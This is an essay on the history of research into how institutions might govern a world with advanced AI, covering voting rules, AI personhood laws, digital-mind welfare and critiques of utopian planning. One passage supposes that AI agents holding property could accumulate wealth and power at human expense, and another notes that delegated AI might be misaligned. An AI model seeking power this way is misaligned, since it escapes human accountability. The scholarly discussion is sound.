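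Caviola and Saad cite *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, a 2024 report by Robert Long and colleagues, among works that treat digital minds as a realistic near-term possibility and call for preparations to begin now. They also report that Anthropic had started a research programme on the welfare of its models and published a welfare assessment alongside one of them. In 2025 they knew of no other leading AI company that had publicly acknowledged that current development might produce digital minds, and of no government with a plan for that possibility.

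Anthropic calls its model's moral status "deeply uncertain", according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). In April 2026 its researchers described emotion-like representations that affect the model's behaviour, but cautioned that these don't reveal whether it feels anything. Some critics suspect that companies emphasise such uncertainty to deflect oversight. Anthropic's measures give the model no vote or property. They are also voluntary and come from the firm that owns the system, so they are not the independent oversight that the *Propositions* wanted to see develop.

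The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue for giving advanced AI agents private-law rights. As AI Frontiers explains their case, letting these agents own property and make contracts could help courts hold them accountable. An agent needs money and computing power to pursue its goals, and a court could threaten to take these away if the agent broke the law. The scheme would not require a theory of consciousness, since companies respond to fines without being conscious. But an agent might use its property to accumulate wealth and power at human expense, and the firms behind it might escape responsibility for harm.

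Copying also weakens the threat of punishment. The *Propositions* warn that punishing individuals may not deter minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a collective goal. If a court bankrupts one copy, a thousand others can continue its project. Bostrom and Shulman suggest aiming the sanction at the group's goals or at the copies' creators, which would involve human companies again. As of September 2026, AI Frontiers still described research on AI personhood as at a very early stage, with much work left to determine whether legal incentives would change an AI's behaviour.

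### Laws that exclude AI

Since 2022, legislators in twelve American states have introduced bills to deny AI legal personhood, declare that it cannot be conscious, or both, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of a report on the subject. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have already enacted such laws. Many of the bills share nearly the same wording, and they have met almost no organised opposition.

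AI was almost an afterthought in the early bills. Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* describes the Idaho and Utah laws as part of a backlash against efforts to extend rights to animals and nature as well as AI. Other sponsors were concerned about political power. Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI* (2023) traces North Dakota's law to fears that digital systems would replace human government. The Tennessee House Republican Caucus's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) reports that the Tennessee sponsors mentioned candidates in Wyoming and abroad who had tried to run AI systems for public office.

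Tennessee's law dates from April 2026 and passed by votes of 26 to 6 and 93 to 2. FastDemocracy, a site that tracks legislation, summarises it as excluding AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware and machines from the word "person" in the state code. Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March, but LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) records no action after 21 April. In September, AI Frontiers did not list Oklahoma among the states with such laws.

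A ban on AI personhood removes the voting problem in the states that adopt it, because copying an AI adds no voters. For now it changes little else, since AI systems have no legal rights, and its main effect is to stop judges from recognising any. It doesn't have to prevent welfare protection, since legislators have outlawed cruelty to animals, which aren't legal persons either. The recent bills in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin go further than denying personhood. They bar AI from marrying or owning property, and they also declare it non-sentient, which would undercut the main reason for protecting it.

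AI Frontiers suggests that banning only AI voting would better address the danger that a company could create huge numbers of digital voters. It also speculates that taking part in elections might teach AI agents civic norms, but gives no evidence. A ban limited to voting would still allow welfare laws and the property rights that Salib and Goldstein propose, and the electorate could stay human until somebody had a workable rule for handling copies.

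The exclusion laws are harder to correct. The Regulatory Review found that none of them has an expiry date or requires scientific review. It proposes that such laws lapse after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that legislators reconsider them if a scientific body such as the US National Academies finds that the evidence has changed. An animal-rights group has challenged Utah's law on the ground that it violates the separation of powers, and the challenge was still pending in June 2026. A compulsory review would be a modest version of the principles that Dafoe hoped would "learn with us". But only humans would elect the legislators who carried it out, so the existing electorate would decide whom to admit, as in Yudkowsky's scheme.

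## 2020 to 2022: why the questions resisted research

While Shulman and Bostrom were working out how copied minds might vote, Dafoe grew doubtful about designing institutions far in advance. In 2018 he had hoped that researchers would "envision, blueprint, and advance" ideal institutions. In a September 2020 essay he wrote that any attempt to draft a blueprint many years ahead was "almost guaranteed to fail".

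He was writing about one problem, the international control of AI, which arises if countries compete so hard to develop AI that they endanger everyone. In 2018 he had put most of this in his politics cluster, not under ideal governance, so he was not withdrawing his call for research on ideal governance. The 2020 essay also lists "constitution design" among the field's problems, which is how the developer of a superintelligence should set up control over it and share the gains. But his reason for the prediction applies to ideal governance too. A good plan depends on how strong governments are at the time, what kind of danger AI poses, which parts of its development anyone can control and how well the great powers get along, and nobody in 2020 could know these things.

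Dafoe's example was nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard see early that the world would have to control them. When governments tried to do this in 1945 and 1946, the outcome depended on espionage, quarrels over Eastern Europe, the technical details of making a bomb and the characters of a few men. Dafoe thought the most serious plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, would not have existed without scientists like Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves almost stopped it, and Bernard Baruch, who had to present it, distorted it and argued for it badly. Even a planner who knew all the physics in 1913 would not have foreseen Baruch's role.

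Dafoe nevertheless thought planning worthwhile, and quoted Eisenhower's maxim that "plans are useless, but planning is indispensable". He guessed, without giving data, that about 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from assets other than its findings. (For technical safety research he put the share lower, though still above half.) Researchers become more competent, gain authority and contacts, and train junior colleagues, so that experts are ready when someone has to make a decision. If he is right, a study of export controls may do more good than an equally clever constitution for a body that doesn't exist, because officials will want to talk to the person who wrote it. Dafoe did not draw this conclusion. He still advised most people to concentrate on producing good research, and he thought findings would matter more once a problem was urgent and needed a written solution, with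 the drafting of a constitution for an important new institution as the extreme case.

### What the Handbook kept

In May 2022 Dafoe wrote the first chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, edited by Bullock, Chen and colleagues. The chapter doesn't use the phrase "ideal governance", but part of the idea survives in its definition of the field, which includes the hope that institutions will promote good decisions ("effective, safe, inclusive, legitimate, adaptive"). His 2019 slides defined the field with the same adjectives except "safe".

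The chapter also has a checklist for judging whether an institution fits a problem. The criteria are whether it covers the right territory and issues, whether it represents the people affected and they accept it as legitimate, and whether it has the technical knowledge, administrative competence and power to change people's behaviour. Dafoe applies the checklist to self-driving cars. Road safety agencies already have roughly the right remit, so he can list what they would need to add, such as methods for testing software in simulators and a plan for hackers who take over a whole fleet. He expects more trouble the further a problem lies from any competent and legitimate institution. An idea with clear public benefits can still fail if institutions would have to change too much. Dafoe gives the example of local libraries, which cannot offer every out-of-copyright book free in digital form because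 Congress has been unable to update copyright law. A world AI authority would require far greater changes than that update.

The method therefore works best where ideal governance is least needed. Dafoe was still as ambitious about the goal as before. The chapter suggests that powerful technology and rivalry between great powers may be incompatible with humanity's long-run flourishing, and that strong global institutions may eventually be required. But he also thought the world might not agree enough on its social goals to build them. He advised pursuing "scalable governance", meaning work on today's problems that will also help with extreme ones later. He also asked for a "positive agenda" on how AI could strengthen liberal institutions, which is much narrower than the positive visions of 2018.

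### Muehlhauser's three bottlenecks

Luke Muehlhauser led grantmaking on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, which had looked for good projects since about 2015 but could not spend as fast as it wanted to. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (Muehlhauser, 2021), he blamed this on three bottlenecks.

There were too few suitable people. He estimated that a few thousand people in the world were primarily longtermists, compared with about 700,000 registered Libertarian voters in the United States. Only some of those longtermists had the skills and interest for AI governance, so most of his grants went to people who did not share the longtermist view and might never have heard of it.

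Muehlhauser could have hired many more such people if he had known what to ask them for. The second bottleneck was this lack of clarity about intermediate goals, meaning goals that could be achieved soon and would make a good long-run outcome more likely. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing them with other veterans of the field. They agreed on very little, and disagreed about whether faster or slower progress in AI would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe. He thought there might be even less consensus than a few years earlier. He called this normal for a "wicked problem", a planners' term for a problem that people cannot agree on how to define. But he had found it harder to reach a common strategy on AI than on pandemics, another of Open Philanthropy's subjects.

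The obvious remedy was to pay for research on which goals to pursue, but here he met the third bottleneck. It is hard to write a self-contained research brief that someone who isn't thinking about the very long run could carry out. The bottlenecks reinforce one another because a funder with few longtermists needs outsiders, outsiders need clear goals or a clear brief, and only the few longtermists can supply either.

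All this concerns longtermist AI governance as a whole, so it can't by itself explain why ideal governance did worse than the other clusters. Knowing which institutions to aim for wouldn't have removed the second bottleneck, because two people who both want a democratic world authority can still disagree about whether slowing AI down this year makes one more likely. The third bottleneck probably did affect ideal governance more. A funder can commission an economist's report on which companies make the machines that print chips, but it is much less clear what to ask for in a study of the best constitution for the world. The post-2015 research that Muehlhauser had found most informative fits this explanation, since none of the work he listed is about designing institutions. The list consists of forecasts of AI progress, studies of the semiconductor supply chain and Hanson's book *The Age of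 Em*, which predicts how a society of copied human minds would work.

Muehlhauser's advice may also have deterred people. He warned that several people, including himself, had tried to bring strategic clarity to the field without obvious success. In most cases he recommended that newcomers first study many subjects, talk to veterans and work in a government or a leading AI lab, or else take a narrow question from someone more experienced. This would discourage a graduate student who wanted to start with a world constitution. But he doesn't mention any ideal governance project that he turned down or somebody abandoned, so this is evidence of a general obstacle, not of particular researchers giving up.

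### One voting rule, four difficulties

Separating the difficulties helps, because a method that removes one can leave the others in place. The question of what voting rule a world AI authority should use illustrates them. Suppose the authority has nine members, who vote on whether to halt an AI project that might be dangerous. The authority and the figures about it are imaginary.

There are no existing cases of institutions governing a world with AGI. Researchers can study the United Nations Security Council to learn what vetoes do, but the council has never had to control a machine that might make one member stronger than all the others combined. Researchers have to judge whether any lesson from an existing body would hold under that strain, and they can't settle this by studying the body itself.

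Feedback would be scarce even after the authority existed. Suppose it fails to stop one in a hundred dangerous projects under one voting rule and one in fifty under another. If two such authorities, one under each rule, each faced five dangerous projects, there would be about an 86% chance that neither failed, and observers could not tell from their records that one rule was twice as risky. If they did learn this from a failure, it might be too late to change the rule.

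The best rule also depends on technical facts that nobody knows yet. If a project can become dangerous within days, a chair may need emergency powers, but if danger builds up over years, members have time for long debates. Dafoe's 2020 essay describes three pictures of advanced AI that differ even on what there would be to vote on. In one, a single superintelligence, or a few, can outwit everyone else, so the vote on halting a project could be the most important vote in history. In another, many people own an ecology of AI systems and services, and there is no single project to halt. In the third, AI resembles electricity or the steam engine and does its harm through gradual changes in wages, surveillance and military power, most of which an authority that votes on individual projects would miss.

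Finally, there is no agreed measure of success, and more knowledge would not provide one. Suppose each of the nine members recognises a dangerous project 80% of the time, wrongly sees danger in a safe one 20% of the time, and decides independently. The chances of each kind of mistake are easy to compute.

| Votes needed to halt a project | Chance of letting a dangerous project continue | Chance of halting a safe project |
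|---|---|---|
| 3 of 9 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 5 of 9 | 2% | 2% |
| 6 of 9 | 8.6% | 0.3% |

Someone who thinks a single dangerous project could end civilisation will want the first rule. Those who think the safe projects would cure diseases, or who fear an authority that closes a quarter of all honest laboratories, will want one of the others. This is Dafoe's conflict between security and autonomy, and it remains even though the table shows exactly how each rule performs.

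The Handbook chapter gives a real example of this, the software that American courts have used to predict which defendants will commit further crimes. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the software was much more likely to wrongly flag black defendants as future reoffenders than white ones. Researchers then showed that if the groups reoffend at different rates, imperfect software must fail at least one of three reasonable tests of fairness: equal rates of false alarms, equal rates of missed reoffenders, and scores that mean the same thing for each group. Courts have plenty of cases, they find out later who reoffended, and the mathematics is settled, but people still disagree about which test matters. A world authority would face the same problem without plenty of cases, known outcomes or settled mathematics.

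### Karnofsky's missing experts

Karnofsky (2022), in *Ideal governance (for companies, countries and more)*, suggested a way to find some cases. Karnofsky, a head of the organisation where Muehlhauser worked, wanted to know what governance system people should set up if they were free to design one from scratch. Less than four years after Dafoe had named a research cluster "AI ideal governance", Karnofsky knew of little literature on the question apart from voting theory, and he asked readers to send him more.

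His version is broader than Dafoe's, since it covers clubs and companies as well as the world. He was looking for designs unlike those in common use, such as sortition, the choosing of decision-makers by lot. For example, a thousand randomly chosen Americans might be paid to spend several months considering the candidates and then elect the president. In quadratic voting, people can cast extra votes on the issues they care about most, but the price rises with the square of the number, so three votes cost nine times as much as one. Soft term limits would require an official to win a larger majority at each re-election. A "reset" clause would make an organisation choose a new constitution every so many years from the ten drafts with the most signatures.

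He also discussed proportional chances voting, which philosophers had proposed for a person torn between several moral theories. If 70% of members favour a motion, a lottery gives it a 70% chance of passing. Members bargain before they vote, and even a small minority has something to offer because each vote it brings over raises the majority's chances. Karnofsky wondered what would stop the losers from asking for another vote. In the illustration this would be a serious flaw. If seven of the nine members wanted to halt a project, the lottery would let it continue 22% of the time, and if the other two could force the same vote five times, they would have about a 72% chance of winning at least once. The rule could be reckless when one bad result is permanent, even if it is fair to minorities when a club divides its budget.

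Karnofsky wanted experts to do three kinds of work. The first was to collect and invent designs for institutions. The second was to build theories, as economists do, about questions such as which structure gives the best outcome if voters have certain information and weaknesses, or whether a legislature should have one chamber or ten. The third was to study what had happened when companies, cooperatives, shared houses or even lunch tables tried unusual forms of governance. He expected the most useful studies to be qualitative reports of which problems came up.

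AI companies would be the first to use the results. Karnofsky had spoken with more than three organisations that found every standard structure unsatisfactory. Shareholders would control an ordinary company, although its decisions might affect the whole world. A nonprofit's board often answers to nobody, and founders who keep a majority of the shares are close to dictators. Giving everyone in the world a vote would be a poor fit for a small, unknown company. These organisations usually copied a common structure with a few changes and hoped to work out the rest later. This worried him because a structure gets harder to change as more people gain a stake in it.

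Small organisations provide both cases and feedback, since a cooperative can change its rules after one bad year. One commenter proposed studying organisations that run on cryptocurrency software, because their rules vary widely and their votes and results are public. But members of a cooperative can leave, and cooperatives have no armies. A rule may work in a cooperative because nobody gains much by breaking it, whereas people would have much more to gain by breaking the rules of a world AI authority. Studying small groups also reveals nothing about how fast AI will develop. Theory helps a little with that, because a researcher can work out which rules suit fast development and which suit slow. As for measuring success, Karnofsky noted that voting theory already deals with how to define what serves voters' interests, but it offers several definitions, and people can still disagree about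 which to use.

One commenter, an investor who had been a director of three private companies, wrote that firms mostly haven't tried unusual structures because "they aren't legally possible", so there may be fewer cases than Karnofsky hoped. Another complained that people interested in the subject concentrate on voting and neglect how to remove corrupt leaders, keep judges independent and many other things. The complaint applies to the illustration above, since the right threshold is no use if the chair can ignore the vote. Karnofsky thought that much depends on who is in charge and on an organisation's habits, but that formal rules influence both.

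Several commenters pointed him to existing scholarship, including Nobel laureate Elinor Ostrom's work. Dafoe had told the field in 2018 to recruit people who already study institutions, and the exchange suggests that the field still had limited contact with them.

### Forethought's smaller projects

In 2025 Forethought tried to divide the subject into smaller parts. MacAskill's list, *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, has six areas: preventing autocracy after AGI, governing projects to build superintelligence, governing deep space, giving AI a good character, deciding on AI rights, and building AI that helps people to reason and make decisions. He hoped that further work would take these "from inchoate to tractable". In the longer Forethought essay behind the list, he warned that he had not vetted the ideas deeply and expected many to prove misguided or even harmful.

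The division eases Muehlhauser's third bottleneck. For example, it is unclear which private uses of resources in space would violate the Outer Space Treaty. A funder could describe that project in a paragraph, and a space lawyer could work on it without a view on the next billion years. The answer would matter a great deal if a company began to claim asteroids.

MacAskill proposes making new institutions temporary to deal with the lack of feedback. Laws and treaties would lapse after, say, 20 years unless they were renewed. If AI speeds everything up, 20 years may be far too long, so he suggests that a law could instead expire after computers have done a certain amount of work. His precedent is Intelsat, the American-led project that built the first global communications satellite network. It began in the 1960s under interim agreements. Negotiations for definitive ones started after five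 years and took another four, and MacAskill thinks the temporary terms helped to persuade other countries to join. Temporary terms also reduce the dependence on unknown technical facts, because the founders can leave some questions until they know more. They don't help if the first years decide everything, because a country that gains overwhelming power under the interim rules will still have it when they expire.

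For voting rules, he proposes realistic simulations that test procedures against one another before anyone adopts them. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on balancing power between humans and AI, also calls for case studies and interactive simulations. Simulations can produce thousands of artificial cases, including rare disasters that no real authority would survive. But their results depend on how the programmers expect governments to behave, and someone has to specify which outcomes count as good.

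MacAskill's essay also gives a reason not to wait for AI to design better institutions, because people may not adopt the best procedure even when they know what it is. Decades of research have favoured methods such as approval voting, in which voters endorse as many candidates as they like, but he knows of no major institution that has made significant use of the findings. Changing the procedure changes who has power, and those who would lose it resist. Rules chosen early may therefore last, however good the later advice is. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) argues that institutions designed by AI will probably outperform those designed by humans one day, if AI keeps improving. That could be a reason to wait, but the paper also warns that handing over such decisions without clear rules would be dangerous, since the AI may be misaligned and citizens may go unrepresented.

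The list helps least with deciding what counts as success. MacAskill says he has no good answers on AI rights or the division of space. A commenter on the forum version of *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* argued that people agree more about what to avoid than about what to seek. If so, researchers can judge a design by whether it prevents a coup or a world dictatorship, which most people would count as failures. That test would be enough for the first item on the list, but not for dividing up space. In *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), he accepts that improving the future is probably less tractable than ensuring humanity survives, and bases his case on the scale of the problem and how few people work on it.

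One line of this work led to a specific proposal for a voting rule. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* left voting shares to future research, and MacAskill proposed a set of shares in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The United States would have 52% of the votes in a joint project and could decide most matters alone, because MacAskill thinks it would otherwise refuse to join. Major decisions, such as which values to give the AI, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founding countries.

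The proposal is specific enough to criticise easily, as MacAskill intended. Votes follow shares in the project, and 23% of the shares are open to both countries and companies, but only countries may vote. If companies bought that whole portion and the votes attached to it lapsed, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77, or 67.5%. It would then meet the two-thirds threshold by itself and would need to satisfy only the second condition, the consent of six founders. A later draft could easily fix this. MacAskill called the proposal "almost certainly off-base in the specifics" and wrote, without giving a reason, that he had no current plans to pursue this line of research further.

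## 2021 and 2022: the objection that a small group should not design everyone's future

MacAskill's draft for an international AGI project gives the United States 52% of the votes. Someone might find every figure in it sensible and still ask what entitles a philosopher in Oxford to propose how the world's votes should be divided. People have long made this complaint about political blueprints, and it combines four objections. The designers may be unrepresentative of those who would live under the design. They may know too little to design it well. People who disagree about how to live may have no ideal in common. And an attractive enough goal may seem to excuse terrible means. These objections need separate answers. Choosing designers from every continent would make them more representative, but they still couldn't foresee how AI will develop, and even perfect foresight wouldn't let them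 make everyone want the same kind of society.

### Popper, Nozick and Gaus

The charges about ignorance and bad means owe much to Karl Popper, who wrote *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) in exile from Austria. Popper distinguished utopian from piecemeal social engineering. A utopian engineer first decides what the ideal society is, then judges every step by whether it leads there. A piecemeal engineer looks for the worst existing evils and reforms institutions, such as unemployment insurance, one at a time. If a reform fails, people can see what went wrong and undo it without much harm. When a government changes everything at once, nobody can tell which change caused which result. The government will also be tempted to silence complaints, because it can't stop a decades-long plan for each one. It then loses the information it most needs.

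Popper's argument about means starts from the claim that no scientific method can settle what the ultimate goal should be. Utopians with different goals therefore have to win one another over or crush one another. A plan for the whole of society also takes more than a generation to carry out, so people may suffer for an ideal that their successors abandon.

His alternative assumes that a society survives its mistakes and can learn from them. That is doubtful when an authority has to stop dangerous AI projects, because society might not survive the authority's first failure. But ignorance is at least as much of a problem for a designer who tries to get everything right beforehand, so the example counts against both methods.

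Robert Nozick was more concerned with disagreement. Near the end of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he lists dozens of people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and Moses, and asks whether one kind of life is really best for all of them. He proposed a framework in which people could start whatever communities they liked, including strictly religious or communist ones, while a minimal state enforced everyone's right to leave and stopped communities from attacking one another. He also distinguished designing a good society from filtering, in which people try many arrangements and abandon the bad ones. Filtering requires less knowledge because nobody has to describe the best arrangement in advance.

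Nozick knew that real people can't always afford to move, and that a community might hide the alternatives from its members. AI adds two difficulties. A community that builds superintelligence could overpower all the others, so the minimal state would have to control AI development everywhere and would no longer be very minimal. A community might also create digital minds that never want to leave, so their staying would be no evidence that life there was good, even if they had the right to leave.

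Gerald Gaus, an American political philosopher, made the charge of ignorance more precise in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). He pictures possible societies as a landscape in which similar societies lie close together and more just ones stand higher. If the ground rises smoothly to a single summit, people can reach it by always going uphill, without knowing where it is. An ideal is useful only if the landscape is rugged, because climbing the nearest hill may then lead away from the highest one. But on rugged ground even similar societies can differ greatly in justice, so people can judge with much confidence only the societies close to their own, and they know least about the distant ideal.

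Suppose a society scores 50 for justice and a nearby reform would certainly raise it to 60. A distant ideal appears to score 100 but is equally likely to turn out to score 20. Its expected score is also 60, before subtracting anything for bad years during the transition. Gaus called giving up clear nearby improvements for such an uncertain ideal "the tyranny of the ideal".

This is good advice for a society that can stay close to the arrangements it knows, but building AGI may soon take a society far from them, whether or not it intends that. It would then have to compare unfamiliar arrangements anyway.

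### Cremer and Kemp

*Democratising Risk* makes all four charges, but against existential-risk studies as a whole, not ideal governance specifically. Carla Zoe Cremer, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp, then at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, posted the paper on 28 December 2021.

Cremer and Kemp object to what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines three beliefs: that it is valuable to explore lives beyond present human limits (transhumanism), that people should maximise total well-being (total utilitarianism), and that, in some situations at least, people should choose whatever is best for the very long run (strong longtermism). Someone who accepts all three may count a billion years of sustainable, equal and technologically stagnant human life as an existential catastrophe, because humanity would never reach its potential.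 Cremer and Kemp think few people would agree.

Cremer and Kemp's evidence for this is suggestive. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men. But philosophers aren't the public, and an association's membership doesn't show how many other people would accept its ideas. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge the second point and ask for more surveys. They have better evidence about the researchers, who cluster in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area and depend heavily on money from a few billionaires.

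Cremer and Kemp argue that these scholars seek influence and get it, so they can't be defended on the grounds that they only make suggestions. A report by the UN Secretary-General referred to existential risk, and Boris Johnson cited Ord as Britain's prime minister. Cremer and Kemp also complain that researchers in the field seldom ask whether to build dangerous technology at all. Ord's book, for example, recommends research on aligned AGI rather than a moratorium or surveys of citizens. The criticism also applies to ideal governance, because anyone who designs institutions for a world with AGI starts from a world that many people might have refused.

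Cremer and Kemp add to Stocker's doubts about the order of steps in the long reflection. Ord wanted humanity to become safe from threats to its potential before deciding what that potential is. But to know which threats to remove, people must already have some idea of the potential they are protecting. Cremer and Kemp grant that nearly everyone would reject extinction or a nuclear winter. Beyond such cases, they argue, a definition of existential risk that looks neutral can hide its writer's values. They prefer Bostrom's early definition because its transhumanism is at least explicit.

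On bad means, Cremer and Kemp describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments use an emergency to enlarge their own powers. The threat of nuclear war led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear attack, and to build up great secrecy around its weapons. They also cite a study of natural disasters that found more deaths where the executive used more emergency powers, even after allowing for the severity and size of the disaster. This doesn't prove that the powers caused the deaths, since badly prepared governments may both use more emergency powers and have more deaths, but it doesn't support the idea that such powers save lives.

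Cremer and Kemp apply the argument to Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future invention might destroy civilisation by default. One of his solutions would make everybody wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, monitored by officials who could send in the police. The criticism bears on ideal governance because the conditional stabilisation that Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn wanted might require the same kind of surveillance. Bostrom meant such measures only for a world that can't survive without them. Cremer and Kemp reply that a would-be autocrat could easily ignore that condition, and that the military establishments, technology firms and states that create the worst hazards often control the surveillance too. They compare the danger to Stalin's use of Marx, who never intended to justify a dictatorship.

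Despite these objections, they proposed a subject called existential ethics, which would study "the ethical implications of different societal forms" separately from the scientific study of catastrophes. It would address many of the same questions as ideal governance. They wanted a more diverse group of researchers to do the work, and citizens' assemblies to deliberate on any resulting policy.

Part of their case for this is a result by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a diverse group of problem-solvers outperforms a more uniform group of individually better ones. The result assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as a better solution. It therefore supports using diverse groups to estimate how likely a disaster is, but it can't show that they will find the right balance between safety and freedom. The argument for including them in that second decision has to be that people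 are entitled to a say in what happens to them.

### A defence of ideal theories

In 2022, the writer who asked on the Effective Altruism Forum what a safety-minded AI lab would have in its constitution tried to answer such objections. He defended AI ideal governance against the claims that it is dangerous, discourages people and doesn't help them decide what to do, and he distinguished it from utopianism. Choosing officials by lot, for example, is a proposal about how institutions should look, but it is hardly a utopia.

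He accepted that many utopias leave little room for different kinds of life, but denied that they have to. A designer can propose rules for institutions and say nothing about private life, or can aim at freedom itself. He cited a poll in which Karnofsky asked people to choose between several utopias, and a world organised around freedom did much better than the less liberal ones. But one commenter noticed that this world also offered everyone whatever they could want. A version that left out wealth and happiness came third, and even it told people they could do whatever they wanted. The poll may show only that people like freedom when they have the means to use it.

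He answered Popper's fear that a beautiful goal will be used to excuse ugly means by arguing that a utopia can be a provisional destination, which people replace when they think of a better one. It can also work like a thought experiment that shows what a society devoted to one virtue would have to give up. He admitted that neither point guarantees that readers will behave sensibly, and recommended plenty of open criticism.

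One objection is that ideals discourage people. A distant ideal may make the present look hopeless, or seem too odd to take seriously. Fear of catastrophe may also motivate people better, since nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad. The author thought that different people respond to different things, and cited the role of utopian ideas in the growth of Silicon Valley. That example is good evidence that visions can motivate people, but it won't reassure anyone who worries about a small group designing the future.

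His case for practical usefulness rests on an example about work. If people want AI to take over dull tasks and leave them fulfilling jobs, developers should build systems that work alongside humans. If they want AI to do all the work, a basic income matters more. The choice affects policy now, even if nobody knows how far automation will go. The example works because both options are fairly familiar. Comparing constitutions for a world nobody has seen is much harder, as Gaus's argument implies.

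### Too strange to be respectable?

A reader objected in the comments that the post had dealt too briefly with how odd this research could seem. He thought any detailed theory of government after AGI would look weird because it would describe an unfamiliar world. An educated person from a medieval monarchy would be baffled by a modern democracy, and would wonder how a country could keep order without a ruler chosen by God, or escape floods and plagues when its economy depended on lending at interest. The reader expected AI to change society at least as much. AI safety and governance already struggled to be taken seriously, and he wanted a better argument that ideal governance wouldn't discredit them.

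The author answered that theories about the nearer future, such as the future of work, need not seem so strange. The reader replied that he couldn't see how such theories differed from what GovAI and similar groups were already doing. He thought questions about the distant future would be odd even when they sounded mundane. For example, the question of legal personhood for digital workers requires people to imagine such workers, then their legal status, then the ethics of a digital civilisation, while the question of how to prevent an arms race with China requires none of this. He was particularly afraid that hostile articles would put off possible collaborators before they had heard the serious case.

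The author conceded that he "didn't take the 'weirdness problem' seriously enough". He found it especially pressing for longtermists at the time because of the debates around MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, published in August 2022 (80,000 Hours, 2022). He and the reader probably still disagreed about how far the problem extended, though the reader said he largely supported research on institutional design.

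The reader's argument is about reputation and doesn't show that any theory is wrong. His medieval visitor, after all, would have been wrong about lending and floods. What sounds strange can also change quickly. After the recent American state bills on AI personhood, it is hard to call his example too odd for respectable people to discuss, though the bills haven't made digital citizenship a popular cause.

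### Can designers avoid imposing their values?

One reply to the charge of presumption is to design a procedure and let other people choose the outcome. Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition was an early attempt at this. The difficulty is that the procedure can decide the result. Suppose people must choose whether to settle other star systems, and their preferences are as follows. (The figures are illustrative.)

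| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Settle now | Wait a century | Never settle |
| 35% | Never settle | Wait a century | Settle now |
| 25% | Wait a century | Never settle | Settle now |

If the option with the most first choices wins, people settle now. If the top two options go to a runoff, never settling wins by 60% to 40%. If the winner is the option that beats each of the others in a separate vote, people wait a century. All three rules are reasonable, but they lead to different futures. A designer who knew the voters' preferences could choose the future by choosing the rule, which is a reason to agree on the rule before anyone knows who will benefit from it. Somebody still has to decide who may vote and which options are on the ballot.

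Treating the ideal as revisable is a better answer to the charge of ignorance, since people can then correct what the designers got wrong. Its weakness is that those who benefit from the first version may block changes to it. In Cremer and Kemp's example, the president's power to order a nuclear attack was a response to the danger of sudden war, and it is still in place decades later. An expiry date, as in MacAskill's proposal for temporary institutions, at least puts the burden on those who want to keep the arrangement.

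Defenders of ideal governance can also argue that if scholars stay silent, whoever builds AGI will design the future alone. *The Governance Problem and the "Pretty Good" X-Risk*, a forum essay, predicts that the organisations and ideas with power just before superintelligence will determine how people use it. Friederich (2023), in *Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies*, argues that even AGI systems that always try to do what their operators want would create catastrophic risks, mainly because of the power involved. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said that many companies want to build AGI but have no vision of how humans could live with trillions of AI beings, and called the future they are heading for "a void". He added that he had no clue what a good society of that kind would look like either.

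This argument refutes the view that nobody should propose anything, but it doesn't show that a few longtermist philosophers should be the ones to do it. It is strongest as a case for many rival proposals by people who have no power to carry them out. One speaker on a Future of Life Institute podcast about positive futures also wanted more pluralistic visions, and thought that a "very monolithic vision" had given optimism a bad name with some people.

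People who propose policies can also end up with the power to carry them out, without the public having any more say. Some of those behind the Windfall Clause, for example, later held senior posts at AI companies.

### The charge against AI companies

The objection applies more strongly to the companies than to scholars, because a company can build an unrepresentative ideal into a product that hundreds of millions of people use. In the 2024 book version of their paper, Cremer and Kemp repeat that the techno-utopian approach doesn't represent most people's values, and add that it suits elites "who are also contributing to existential risk".

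By 2025 and 2026, the argument had become more about concentrated power than about blueprints. In a conversation that SayIt (2025) published in August, a fellow at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI described a tradition that values spreading power for its own sake. Its supporters resist too much concentration, even for the sake of safety or speed, because they want democracies to remain able to steer. This view would count against a company that promised to use superintelligence well, however good its intentions, and against a single international project that promised the same. Altman accepted part of the point when he called for democratic processes.

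### Did the objection deter anyone?

There is very little evidence that the objection deterred people from working on ideal governance. Muehlhauser, who as a grantmaker was in a good position to know, does not include presumption among the three bottlenecks in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*. The closest case is a commenter on the 2022 defence, who wrote that the post had made them much more sympathetic to ideal governance but still doubted that many people should work on it, because applied AI policy might be more useful. This is only weak evidence that nobody was deterred, since people who stay away from a subject rarely publish their reasons.

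The pressure on the critics is better documented. In a companion post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer said the paper was the most emotionally draining one she and Kemp had ever written. They lost friends, collaborators and mentors in disputes over whether to publish it and whether funders would turn against them and their institutions. She said they didn't know whether the fears about funding were justified.

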